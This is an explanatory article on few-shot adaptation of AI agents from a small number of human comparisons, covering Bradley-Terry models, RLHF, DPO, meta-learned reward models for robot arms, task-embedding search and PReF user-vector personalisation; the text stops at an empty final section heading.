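# Few-shot adaptation of AI agents from limited human feedback

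## What a few human judgements can tell an agent

Few-shot adaptation means using a small number of human judgements, from a handful to about a hundred, to change how an AI agent behaves for a new task or a new person. An agent here is any AI system that chooses actions or outputs, such as a language model that drafts text or the controller of a robot arm. A judgement is any evaluation a person gives the agent, such as a rating, a correction, an edit or a choice between two outputs.

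An AI assistant might write a weekly sales report for a manager who has never written down what she wants from it, and perhaps couldn't. The assistant gives her a half-page draft and a four-page draft on the same figures. She picks the short one, and does so again the next week. By the third week, a human assistant would have concluded that she prefers short reports. The problem of few-shot adaptation is how a machine can draw the same conclusion, and how much confidence the evidence supports.

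Her choice between the drafts is a comparison. It shows which of two outputs she prefers, but includes no score or reason. She may have picked the half-page draft because it was short, or because it put the total in the first line. The assistant's policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, by which it chooses what to do or say. Adaptation succeeds when her choices change the assistant's behaviour so that next month's report suits her. This depends mostly on the assistant's prior, which is whatever it assumes about readers of reports before she has made any choices.

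### From comparisons to behaviour

Most methods translate comparisons into scores. They suppose that every output has a hidden score r, which stands for how much the person likes it, and that the person usually chooses the output with the higher score. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes "usually" exact:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

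The left-hand side is the probability that the person prefers A to B, and σ is the logistic curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. If two drafts have equal scores, the manager is equally likely to choose either. With a gap of 1.39 she chooses the higher-scoring draft 80% of the time, and with a gap of 3 she does so 95% of the time. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) stress in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that only the gap matters. Adding ten points to every draft's score would leave her choices the same, so a comparison never shows whether either draft was any good.

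This is a fairly generous assumption about people. It allows for mistakes, mostly when two outputs are nearly tied, but not for systematic biases, such as a manager favouring whichever draft she reads first. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from comparisons, warns that leaving such biases out of the model can lead to poor inferences about what the person wants.

A reward model is a learned function that predicts an output's score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to comparisons of outputs. They then train the policy by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

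Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the separate reward model and reads the score of an output off the policy itself, from how much more probable the output has become since training began. Putting that score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that ordinary training can reduce directly, with no trial and error:

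$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the request, y_w is the output the person preferred, and y_l is the one they rejected. π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the policy before training, and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. Training averages this loss over all the comparisons. Each step makes preferred outputs more probable and rejected ones less probable, and the pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order affect the update most.

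RLHF and DPO aim at the same solution, and its form is instructive:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the old policy reweighted by score, so an output that had zero probability under the old policy keeps zero probability, however high its score. The comparisons therefore mostly redistribute probability among things the model could already do. This fits the aim Rafailov and colleagues describe, which is to select the desired behaviour from a model's very wide knowledge and abilities.

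Both techniques normally need many judgements, far more than one manager will provide. Gârbacea (2026) notes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that well-resourced projects collect up to hundreds of thousands, and that these describe annotators in general.

### Why a few answers can be enough

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve a list of possibilities, so N answers can distinguish at most 2^N of them. That is 8 possibilities for three answers, 1,024 for ten, and about a million for twenty. Each comparison between two items likewise supplies at most one bit of information. Jamieson and Nowak (2011) use this limit in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* to prove that no method can identify an arbitrary ranking with fewer comparisons than the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible rankings.

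The size of the bound depends on what the agent can rule out beforehand. Suppose the task is to learn how one listener ranks a hundred sounds. If any order is possible, the bound is about 525 comparisons. Now suppose that each sound has a known position on a plane, and that the listener ranks sounds by their distance from some ideal point on it. Jamieson and Nowak's formula then gives more than ten million possible rankings, which lowers the bound to about 24 comparisons. On average, their algorithm uses at most a constant multiple of this lower number.

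The algorithm needs fewer comparisons because it chooses which pairs to ask about. When earlier answers already settle a pair, it infers the result instead of asking. With randomly chosen pairs, it would take almost all 4,950 to determine the ranking. An active query is a question that an agent chooses because it expects to learn the most from the answer.

Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an eye test. The doctor faces millions of possible prescriptions and finds a good one with a handful of "better or worse?" questions, presumably because she understands how prescriptions relate to one another. But by the paper's arithmetic, telling a million prescriptions apart takes at least twenty answers, so she must also start near the right one or stop at one that is close enough. A software agent can do either of these too.

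When the list of options is shorter, an agent needs fewer answers to learn most of what it can. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), a language model asked questions to find which of ten products a user wanted. Identifying one product out of ten takes about 3.3 bits of information, and by the fourth question there was little left to learn.

The manager's assistant can do better still if its list has only two entries, that she wants concise reports or that she wants detailed ones. Suppose it starts with even odds, and each of her choices between drafts matches her true preference 80% of the time. She is then four times as likely to choose the short draft if she prefers concise reports (0.8) as if she prefers detailed ones (0.2). By Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, each choice of the short draft multiplies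 the odds that she prefers concise reports by four. The odds are 4 to 1 after one such choice, 16 to 1 after two and 64 to 1 after three, which is a probability of 98.5%.

This number depends on the answers and on the prior. With answers this unreliable, the first three will all agree only about half the time. If one differs from the other two, the odds fall to 4 to 1, or 80%. An assistant that has met nine people who prefer detail for every one who prefers brevity should start with prior odds of 1 to 9 for brevity, and three choices of the short draft in a row then raise the probability only to 88%. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, so its result would be too confident if the manager was in a hurry all three weeks.

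The most serious limit is that the agent considers only the goals on its list. If she really liked seeing the total in the first line, and the short drafts happened to have it, the calculation still gives "concise" 98.5%, because it compares only the two goals listed.

### The cost of starting without a list

Early work on robots shows how much human time a long list of comparisons takes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought learning from comparisons to deep neural networks and taught simulated robots new behaviours with about an hour of a person's time. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tried to get more out of each comparison. Their agent first explored without any goal, so that even the earliest clips of its behaviour would give a judge something useful to compare. The system also rescored all of the agent's past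 experience every time the reward model changed, so that the agent could keep learning from it.

The method still needed many comparisons. On six simulated manipulation tasks, Lee and colleagues set maximums of 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons for four of them, and of 25,000 and 50,000 for the two harder ones, Sweep Into and Drawer Open. A script with access to the true reward, not a person, made these comparisons. When Lee and colleagues did the judging themselves, they taught simpler skills, using 50 comparisons for a backflip and 200 for a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. Each skill took at most an hour of human time. At 200 comparisons an hour, 50,000 comparisons would take a person 250 hours, or about six working weeks, for a single task.

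PEBBLE's exploration gave the agent some knowledge of how to move and none of what people want done. Its reward model began as a blank neural network that could represent an enormous range of goals, and the comparisons had to single out one of them. (The range of goals isn't everything. The backflip took 50 comparisons with the same kind of blank network, so the difficulty of the task counts too.)

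A year later, Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, cut the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 20 by first training the reward model on ten earlier tasks. An agent that has learned to open windows and drawers, for example, already has most of what it needs to open doors. Their method is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many tasks or people so that a little data is enough for a new one. The training looks for a starting point from which a small update, on a few comparisons from any one task, produces a good reward model for that task, rather than for the reward model that does best on average over the old tasks.

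### Where the agent keeps what it has learned

What the assistant learns from the manager's choices has to be stored, or the assistant will start from even odds again next week. One place to store it is a reward model. A system can share one reward model among all its users and give it a few numbers that represent each person, called a user vector. The reward model only scores drafts, so the system also needs a way to use the scores. It can train the policy against them, or write several drafts and deliver the one with the highest score.

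Feedback can also change the policy's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Developers can retrain the whole network for one person or train a small add-on and leave the rest unchanged, which takes far less computation. In Gârbacea's assessment, adapting weights this way can change behaviour more deeply than a prompt can, and a provider can store and swap small add-ons for millions of users. The overview *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) is less favourable towards training-based methods because they need substantial data from each user, which is often scarce, and risk overfitting, that is, learning the accidents of a few examples as if they were rules.

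The last place is the model's input. In this method, called in-context adaptation, the system adds past choices, or notes about them, to the text that a language model reads before it answers, and no weights change. This has become the usual way to personalise a chatbot. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the products with memory that persists between sessions. The drawback is that space is limited, so the system has to summarise a long history and loses detail.

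A capable language model does not necessarily adapt well in context, as Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) found in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds of their test, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which flight the user chose. The 624 possible users each have different tastes in price, stops, duration and departure time. Five choices among three flights can produce only 243 different sequences, so even a perfect reasoner can't always tell which user it faces, but it doesn't need to, because users with similar tastes mostly choose the same flights. A program that applies Bayes' rule exactly picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

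The language models did much worse, and most of them barely improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 37% after both one round and five. Llama 3 70B, a larger open model from Meta, did best, with 58% after five rounds. Thirty rounds made no meaningful difference. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) attributes part of the poor performance to simple habits, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, which models often do without special training. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

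Further training on transcripts of the Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses, helped. Gemma reached 76% after five rounds with this training, compared with 61% when trained on transcripts with only correct recommendations. The assistant in the always-correct transcripts knew the user's tastes from the start, so its early recommendations relied on information that no newcomer could have. The Bayesian program's guesses show what someone should conclude from the evidence so far.

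Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later examined the internals of the same models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. From the middle layers of the Bayes-trained Gemma, they could recover estimates of the user's tastes close to those of the exact program. They could do this less well with the model trained on correct answers, and they found almost nothing of the kind in the original Gemma. The training therefore seems to have given the model something like a running estimate of the user's tastes, though attempts to change its recommendations by altering that estimate only partly succeeded. The training changed the weights once, using simulated users, and the model could then adapt to a new user from the input alone.

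### Tasks, people and demonstrations

A robot that learns to open a door is adapting to a new task, while the assistant that learns the manager's taste is adapting to a new person. The formulas are the same, but the evidence differs. People largely agree on whether a door is open, so developers can pool comparisons from anyone. They disagree about how long a report should be, and Gârbacea calls such disagreements legitimate differences in what makes a response helpful.

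Pooling feedback does harm when people's preferences differ. Poddar and colleagues describe a population in which one group prefers detailed answers and another prefers concise ones. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to both groups rates the two kinds of answer as equally likely to win, which is accurate for the population as a whole but wrong for every person in it. If one group is larger, the model predicts the majority's preference. Sorting the same data by person reveals the two groups, which gives the agent the prior it needs. A few choices from a reader then indicate which group that reader belongs to.

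An observer can also check whether an agent completed a task, for example by seeing whether a door opened. But an agent learning a person's taste has little to check its guesses against except more of that person's judgements.

Judgements also differ from demonstrations, in which a person does the task and the agent imitates them. If the manager wrote one model report herself, the assistant could learn its length, order and tone together, but she employs the assistant so that she doesn't have to write reports. Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, someone who could never do a backflip can still say which of two attempts was better. Lee and colleagues add that people also find it hard to score behaviour reliably with numbers. Hejna and Sadigh point to cases in which people's demonstrations did not match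 their preferences, so demonstrations are not always a reliable guide to what people want.

An edit is partly a judgement and partly a demonstration. When the manager cuts four pages to half a page, she is judging the draft and also showing the assistant part of the report she wanted, which can provide much more than one bit of information.

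## A robot arm that learns new tasks from fewer comparisons

Most researchers trying to reduce the number of comparisons had looked for better questions to ask. Hejna and Sadigh relied on earlier tasks instead. As far as they knew, their 2022 paper was the first to do this in learning from comparisons.

Their main tests used Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as opening doors, closing windows and pushing blocks. The ten earlier tasks came from Meta-World, as did six new ones, including closing a door and opening a drawer.

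### Preparing the reward model

Each of the ten tasks had 25 variations with the objects in different places, for a total of 250 slightly different goals. For every variation, Hejna and Sadigh recorded a mix of controllers. Some suited that variation, some suited another variation or another task, and a few moved at random, so the recordings ranged from skilled to useless. A program then drew 6,000 pairs of short clips per variation and marked the clip with the higher true reward as preferred. This produced 1.5 million comparisons without any human labeling.

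The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and the sum of those scores enters the Bradley-Terry formula as the score of the whole clip. To train it, Hejna and Sadigh used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method that Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017. MAML adjusts the reward model's weights, ψ, by this rule:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i),\ \mathcal{D}_i\big)$$

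D_i is the set of comparisons from earlier task i, and the loss L is large when the model predicts those comparisons badly. α and β set the sizes of two nested steps.

The inner step starts from ψ and adjusts the weights slightly to better predict 32 comparisons from one task, such as opening a window, which produces a trial reward model for that task. The outer step tests the trial model on 32 comparisons from the same task, does the same for other tasks, and then changes ψ so that the next trial models will predict better. Training keeps only ψ, which becomes the starting point for new tasks.

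*One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies the rule outside robotics, to reward models for language models, treating each user as a task.

### Learning the new task

When a person wants the arm to do something new, the system repeats the following steps:

1. The arm acts under its current policy, for 5,000 time steps in the simulated tests, and the system stores what happened.
2. The system draws pairs of clips from this experience. Three reward models, all pre-trained by MAML, predict which clip of each pair the person will prefer, and the system shows the person the pairs on which the three predictions differ most. (In the first session it picks pairs at random.)
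3. The person says which clip of each pair is better, for 8 to 20 pairs per session.
4. Each reward model returns to its pre-trained weights, and the system fits it from there to all the answers collected so far.
5. The policy trains on the stored experience, with the refitted reward models supplying the scores.

Step 4 discards the previous fit and returns to the pre-trained weights ψ because MAML prepares only that one starting point. A model already fitted to the first eight answers may have moved in a poor direction, and the pre-training doesn't make it easy to correct from there. Starting again from ψ gives every answer equal weight in a short fit, which is the kind of fit used in pre-training.

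Hejna and Sadigh tested this with a version that started from the same pre-trained weights but then trained continuously, without returning to them. On the Meta-World tasks, it generally did better than PEBBLE, which doesn't use earlier tasks, but worse than the full method. The reset mattered less when they taught a simulated cheetah to run at a set speed. The version without the reset ended up only slightly behind the full method, and only on two of three feedback schedules.

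### How much feedback the earlier tasks saved

Hejna and Sadigh limited the six new tasks to a twentieth of PEBBLE's maximum number of comparisons. They allowed 200 for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for the hardest task, Sweep Into. A script with access to the true reward answered the comparisons. The method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all the tasks, and it matched a policy trained directly on the true reward on every task except pressing the button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the smaller numbers of comparisons.

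Halving the budgets again made little difference on three of the tasks, including Sweep Into. Choosing pairs by disagreement rather than at random helped on some tasks, most of all the drawer task, but had no effect on others. This suggests that most of the reduction in comparisons came from the earlier tasks.

Even so, a person making 200 comparisons an hour would need more than twelve hours to make 2,500. On the harder tasks, the method did not achieve the few-shot learning described in the paper's title.

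Hejna and Sadigh also tried the method on a real Franka Panda, a robot arm common in laboratories. Its policies learned in simulation, from a script's answers, to move the hand or push a block to a goal that only the reward model conveyed. They then ran on the real arm, which stopped at these average distances from the goal:

| Task | With earlier tasks | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
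| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing a block, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing a block, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The pre-trained method came closer to the target every time. But Hejna and Sadigh defined success as stopping within 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing, and none of the four average distances meets that standard. Some of the error probably comes from moving from simulation to a real robot, which affected both methods.

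### What changed when people answered

The trials with human feedback used far fewer comparisons, between 36 (moving a point to a target) and 100 (closing a door). One person, who already knew the method and the benchmarks, trained two policies with each method on each of four tasks. Giving feedback took between 22 minutes and about an hour per task, including waiting for the robot to train.

The first problem was that the pairs with the most disagreement often looked identical, differing perhaps only by a slight change in the angle of a joint. Such pairs work very well when a script compares them, because it adds up the true reward of both clips and picks the better one however small the gap. But a person's choice between two nearly equal clips is close to random, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so it carries almost no information. Earlier researchers had mostly used scripts, so they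 had little reason to notice the problem.

Hejna and Sadigh let people skip a pair, though the skip still counted against the budget. They also chose more of the pairs at random and let the policy train for longer between sessions. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that addresses the problem through the choice of pairs. The method learns a representation in which clips that people can easily tell apart lie far from each other, and uses it to find clearer pairs.

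Pre-training also made the questions easier to answer. Late in the window task, the pre-trained system showed the person a choice between a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE still showed pairs of arm positions that were hard to tell apart. On the two Meta-World tasks, the person skipped fewer pairs with the pre-trained system and gave fewer answers that contradicted the true reward. Its reward model already rewarded touching objects, so the clips showed events that a person could judge.

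In another test, four users each gave 48 answers per policy to teach a two-jointed arm to reach a target. The pre-trained method did better than PEBBLE for all four, though its performance began to fall once a user's answers matched the true reward less than 75% of the time. All four users knew robot learning, so the result is weak evidence of how the general public would do.

PEBBLE had failed completely to close the window from a person's answers, but it made real progress on closing the door, because slamming the arm into the door is enough to shut it. The pre-trained reward model rewarded the arm for grasping the handle first. That habit is sensible for most of the earlier tasks but unnecessary here, and the person's answers did not fully overcome it. Pre-training that saves hundreds of comparisons on a typical task can instill a habit that has to be corrected on an unusual one, and a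 hundred answers may not be enough.

Hejna and Sadigh expected that pooling answers from people with different styles would cause further problems. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) address this by sorting users into a fixed number of groups, with one reward model and one policy for each. They intend the method for devices such as exoskeletons, where a company would have to validate every policy before release and so could not ship a separate one to each customer. So far they have tested it only on simulated walking and running robots.

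### Choosing a task instead of learning a reward

Hejna and Sadigh's robot has to train a policy from scratch for each new task, however good its reward model is. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) removed that stage in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*. They trained a single policy on many tasks and gave it an extra input, z, a short list of numbers that represents the task. Changing z can switch a simulated robot from running forwards to running backwards. To adapt the policy to a new task, their method finds the right z without changing any weights.

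The search begins with a pool of candidate values of z. For each candidate, a second network predicts which of two recorded behaviours someone with the corresponding task in mind would prefer. Each human answer matches the predictions for only some candidates. If people never made mistakes, the agent could discard all the others and choose questions that split the remaining pool in half.

People do make mistakes, so Ren and colleagues borrowed from the theory of a guessing game in which some of the answers may be false. Suppose the agent will ask K questions and wants to tolerate up to E wrong answers. After k answers, a candidate that e of them contradict gets this weight:

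$$\text{vol}(z) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{E-e} \binom{K-k}{\ell}$$

A candidate's weight is the number of ways the remaining answers could contain errors without pushing the total number of errors above E. With ten questions and E = 2, every candidate starts with a weight of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. The weight falls to 46 if the first answer agrees with the candidate and to 10 if it contradicts it. After three contradictions, the weight is zero. The agent asks the question whose two possible answers would leave total weights as close to equal as possible, and at the end it chooses the candidate with the fewest contradictions.

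If every answer is correct, ten questions can tell apart up to 1,024 tasks. Allowing for up to two wrong answers means that each task accounts for 56 of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers, so ten questions can be guaranteed to separate at most 18 tasks.

Ren and colleagues tested their method on six simulated running and steering benchmarks, allowing ten questions and giving each answer a 20% chance of being wrong. It clearly beat both random questions and a simple halving search, although the halving search did just as well when the answers contained no errors. For three of the tasks, a person also answered ten questions in each of 20 runs per task. Only 6.2% of these answers were wrong, and the robots did better than with the simulated judge. However, the person saw simple two-dimensional drawings with an arrow for the assigned direction, which are easier to judge than videos of a robot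 arm.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) introduces POEM, a method that changes how the system arranges its tasks. POEM learns a map of tasks on which distance reflects preference. Someone who wants task C and is shown the best behaviours for tasks A and B should prefer A's behaviour exactly when A lies closer to C on the map. This is the same idea as the listener who ranks sounds by their distance from an ideal point, except that POEM has to learn the positions.

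The system is trained to reconstruct each task's reward from its position on the map, produce a good policy from that position, keep the positions spread out in a standard normal distribution, and predict the outcomes of comparisons from closeness on the map. When a new person chooses between two behaviours, POEM rules out the part of the map nearer to the rejected one. It picks the pair for which even the less informative answer rules out as much of the map as possible.

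Xu and Zhu prove that the remaining candidates converge on the right task if the answers contain no errors. The proof assumes that the map has the required property and that the policy is already optimal at every point on it. If the answers contain errors, the bound on the remaining uncertainty has one part that halves with every answer and another that depends on the error level and doesn't shrink with more answers. Xu and Zhu tested the method in simulation with up to ten questions on a cheetah, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and Meta-World, and report a substantial improvement over earlier methods.

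For simple tasks, adapting the policy directly seems to take fewer comparisons than fitting a reward model. Hejna and Sadigh had expected the opposite, because training a policy is harder than fitting a reward model. Their cheetah needed about 100 comparisons to learn a new speed, while POEM's cheetah test stopped at ten. The experiments differ in their details, but the gap makes sense because a reward model has to be accurate enough to train a policy from scratch, while POEM only has to find the right speed among those its policy can already run.

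### Reward code from a language model

All of these methods need a set of related tasks to train on. *ICPL*, or in-context preference learning (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), instead uses a language model, GPT-4, whose prior comes from the text and code it was trained on. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes six reward functions as short programs. The system trains a separate robot policy on each program and records a video of each result. A person picks the best and the worst video. GPT-4 then receives the programs behind those two videos, along with automatically generated notes on how their parts behaved during training, and writes six new programs.

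In each round, finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons. The person then chooses among the five winners, which takes four more, for a total of 49.

On nine simulated tasks, with a program making the choices, 49 comparisons beat three older methods that had 15,000, except on two easy tasks where all of them tied. But Yu and colleagues also ran a version in which GPT-4 wrote the same number of programs and received no feedback at all. Its scores on four of the tasks show where most of the advantage came from:

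| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4, no feedback | ICPL, 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Shadow robot hand | 0.2 | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| Allegro robot hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 |

GPT-4 without feedback already beat the older methods on all seven harder tasks. Adding the program's choices as feedback improved the scores a lot for the walker and the Shadow hand, but little or not at all on the other tasks. The scores also make the approach look somewhat better than it is, because each is the best of five experiments, and each experiment with GPT-4 takes the best of 30 trained robots.

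When five volunteers made the choices, Yu and colleagues judged the results better than those from the version without feedback on three of five tasks. The volunteers may not account for all of the difference, because these trials used the newer GPT-4o. The trials also left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because people could not tell from a video whether it was obeying.

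The most convincing test, making a humanoid jump like a real person, had no true reward to compare with. Without feedback, the method usually produced a robot that lifted one leg and hopped off the other, which counts as a jump by any simple measure of height. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its body before jumping. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the result to the best jump produced without feedback.

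Answering took little effort, but each round meant training six new policies, so the volunteers waited several hours between choices.

### When the new task is unlike the earlier ones

Hejna and Sadigh expect that for a task very different from the earlier ones, a reward model trained from scratch would do better than one adapted from their starting point. They didn't test this, and most of their tests used new tasks similar to the earlier ones. The cheetah trained at speeds from 0.25 to 2.75 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 1.5. The six new Meta-World tasks involved different objects but used the same arm.

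Methods that search among known tasks are more limited. Ren and colleagues' agent always returns the candidate with the fewest contradictions, even if no candidate describes what the person wants. Many contradictions could be a warning, but a careless judge would also produce them. The method also assumes that only the goal changes, so it can't handle a heavier arm or a more slippery floor.

The policy can be the obstacle as well. A single round of reweighting, as in RLHF, can't produce behaviour to which the old policy gives zero probability. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, asked whether repeated rounds could reach behaviour that the first policy almost never shows. In each round the robot makes a batch of attempts, and the user selects the best of them. The system learns one distribution of behaviour from the selected attempts, p⁺, and another from all the successful ones,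 p. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p \left(\frac{p^{+}}{p}\right)^{w}$$

Suppose the user selects high lifts four times as often as low ones. Setting w to 1 multiplies the odds of a high lift by four, and setting it to 2 multiplies them by sixteen. A lift that has zero probability under p will still have zero probability under the formula. But a neural network trained on high lifts will also produce some that are slightly higher than those it was trained on, and the user can select those in the next round.

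After three rounds of 50 attempts, a real arm carried an object at a height of 19.8 cm, up from 10.7 cm. Another 150 attempts, in five rounds, cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. Success rates mostly stayed above 90% on the real arm, but in simulation the most aggressive steering lowered them by 20 to 30%. Rho and colleagues first had to show the robot 100 demonstrations of the basic task, because the pre-trained policy failed at it every time. The user could always select a slightly better attempt because height and speed come in degrees, but would have nothing to choose for a skill with no visible intermediate stage.

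Demonstrations still seem necessary for such skills. *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) reports that steering a policy without changing its weights cannot teach it new behaviours, so its method combines steering with two minutes of further training. Corrections are another option. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) reports that a pre-trained policy succeeded 69% of the time across four tasks, including plugging in Ethernet and USB connectors. Training it to imitate what a person did after taking over the controls, using 50 episodes per task, raised this to 84.5%.

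Reward models can now adapt to larger changes than switching from a window to a door. *Grana* (2026) describes a model that scores a robot's progress on a long job, such as assembling a toy aeroplane. After the model had learned the job on one robot, ten labelled recordings from a different robot reduced its typical error on that robot to about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 9. *Robometer* (2026), a general-purpose reward model trained on comparisons of robot behaviour, had an error of 0.56 in the same test. In a separate test on long tasks, pre-training on shorter ones reduced Grana's error by 16 to 28% in all four settings, while the rival models improved in only two or three.

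## Estimating one user's preferences from about ten comparisons

Ren and colleagues' robots identified a new task by searching for a short list of numbers while the rest of the system stayed fixed. An assistant can learn a new reader's preferences the same way. If people's tastes in writing vary in only a few respects, a few numbers can describe each reader, and a few answers may be enough to estimate those numbers.

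Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a method called PReF on this assumption. It writes a user's reward for answer y to request x as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1 \phi_1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_J \phi_J(x,y) = \lambda^\top \phi(x,y)$$

The J base functions φ are the same for everyone. One might measure how short an answer is, and another how formal. The weights λ, which make up the user vector, differ from person to person. The manager who likes short reports and has no view on formality would have a large weight on the first function and one near zero on the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that she prefers one draft to another is σ(λᵀd), where d is the difference between the two drafts' base scores.

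### Finding the ways in which people differ

Shenfeld and colleagues do not decide in advance what the base functions measure. They start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. An entry of 1 means that the user preferred the first answer of the pair. Suppose the same people chose the first answer in a pair about taxes and in a pair about gardening. The two pairs then probably differ in the same respect, such as length, although their topics have nothing in common. PReF extracts patterns of this kind in three steps:

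1. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique for compressing tables, approximates the table as the product of two smaller ones. One contains J numbers for each user, and the other contains J numbers for each pair.
2. A neural network learns to predict a pair's J numbers from the text, so that it can also score answers that no user has judged.
3. Training adjusts the network and the user vectors together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

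The third step could in principle be enough on its own. But each prediction depends on the product of two unknowns, the weights and the base scores, and training that starts from random values can settle on a poor combination of them. Without the SVD, results varied far more from one training run to the next, especially for new users. The weights and base scores also aren't unique, because doubling every base score and halving every weight leaves all the predictions the same. PReF therefore adds a penalty on large weights.

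### Choosing questions for a new user

Once the base functions are fixed, a new user brings only one unknown, λ. Estimating it is ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes from a weighted sum. Unlike the joint training, this problem has a single best solution, which a computer can find quickly:

$$\hat\lambda = \arg\max_\lambda \; \sum_s \log \sigma(\lambda^\top d_s) \; - \; \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2$$

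Here d_s is the chosen answer's base scores minus the rejected answer's in comparison s, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has a minus sign where the paper prints a plus sign, because a plus sign would make infinitely large weights the best solution.

In an example with two base functions and β = 1, the first pair of answers differs by 1 on the first function and not at all on the second, and the user picks the answer with the higher score. Without a penalty, the best λ₁ would be infinite, because a larger weight always makes that choice more probable. With the penalty, the best value satisfies 1 − σ(λ₁) = λ₁, which gives λ₁ ≈ 0.40, while λ₂ stays at zero. The predicted chance that the user will choose the same way next time is then 60%. Ten such choices in a row would raise λ₁ to 1.63 and the prediction to 84%.

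PReF picks the next question with the help of the Hessian, a matrix that records how tightly the answers so far constrain λ in each direction:

$$H = \sum_s \sigma'(\hat\lambda^\top d_s)\, d_s d_s^\top + \beta I$$

The factor σ′ equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the choice. It is 0.25 for a toss-up and only about 0.05 for a choice that the model could predict with 95% confidence, so predictable answers add little. In the example it is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and the Hessian becomes

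$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1.24 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The uncertainty about a question with difference d is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d). This expression equals √(1/1.24) ≈ 0.90 for a question that varies only the first function by 1, and 1 for a question that varies only the second by 1. The next question should therefore vary the second function, about which the user has so far revealed nothing.

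With more base functions, the best question lies along the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue, the direction in which the user's choices so far have constrained λ least. The system looks for two responses on opposite sides of zero in that direction. Such pairs differ clearly in one respect, so people should find them easier to compare than the nearly identical clips that Hejna and Sadigh's volunteers had trouble judging. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

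After the user answers the questions, the system does not need to change the language model's weights. It can use the scores to choose among several answers or to steer the model as it writes.

### PReF with simulated and real users

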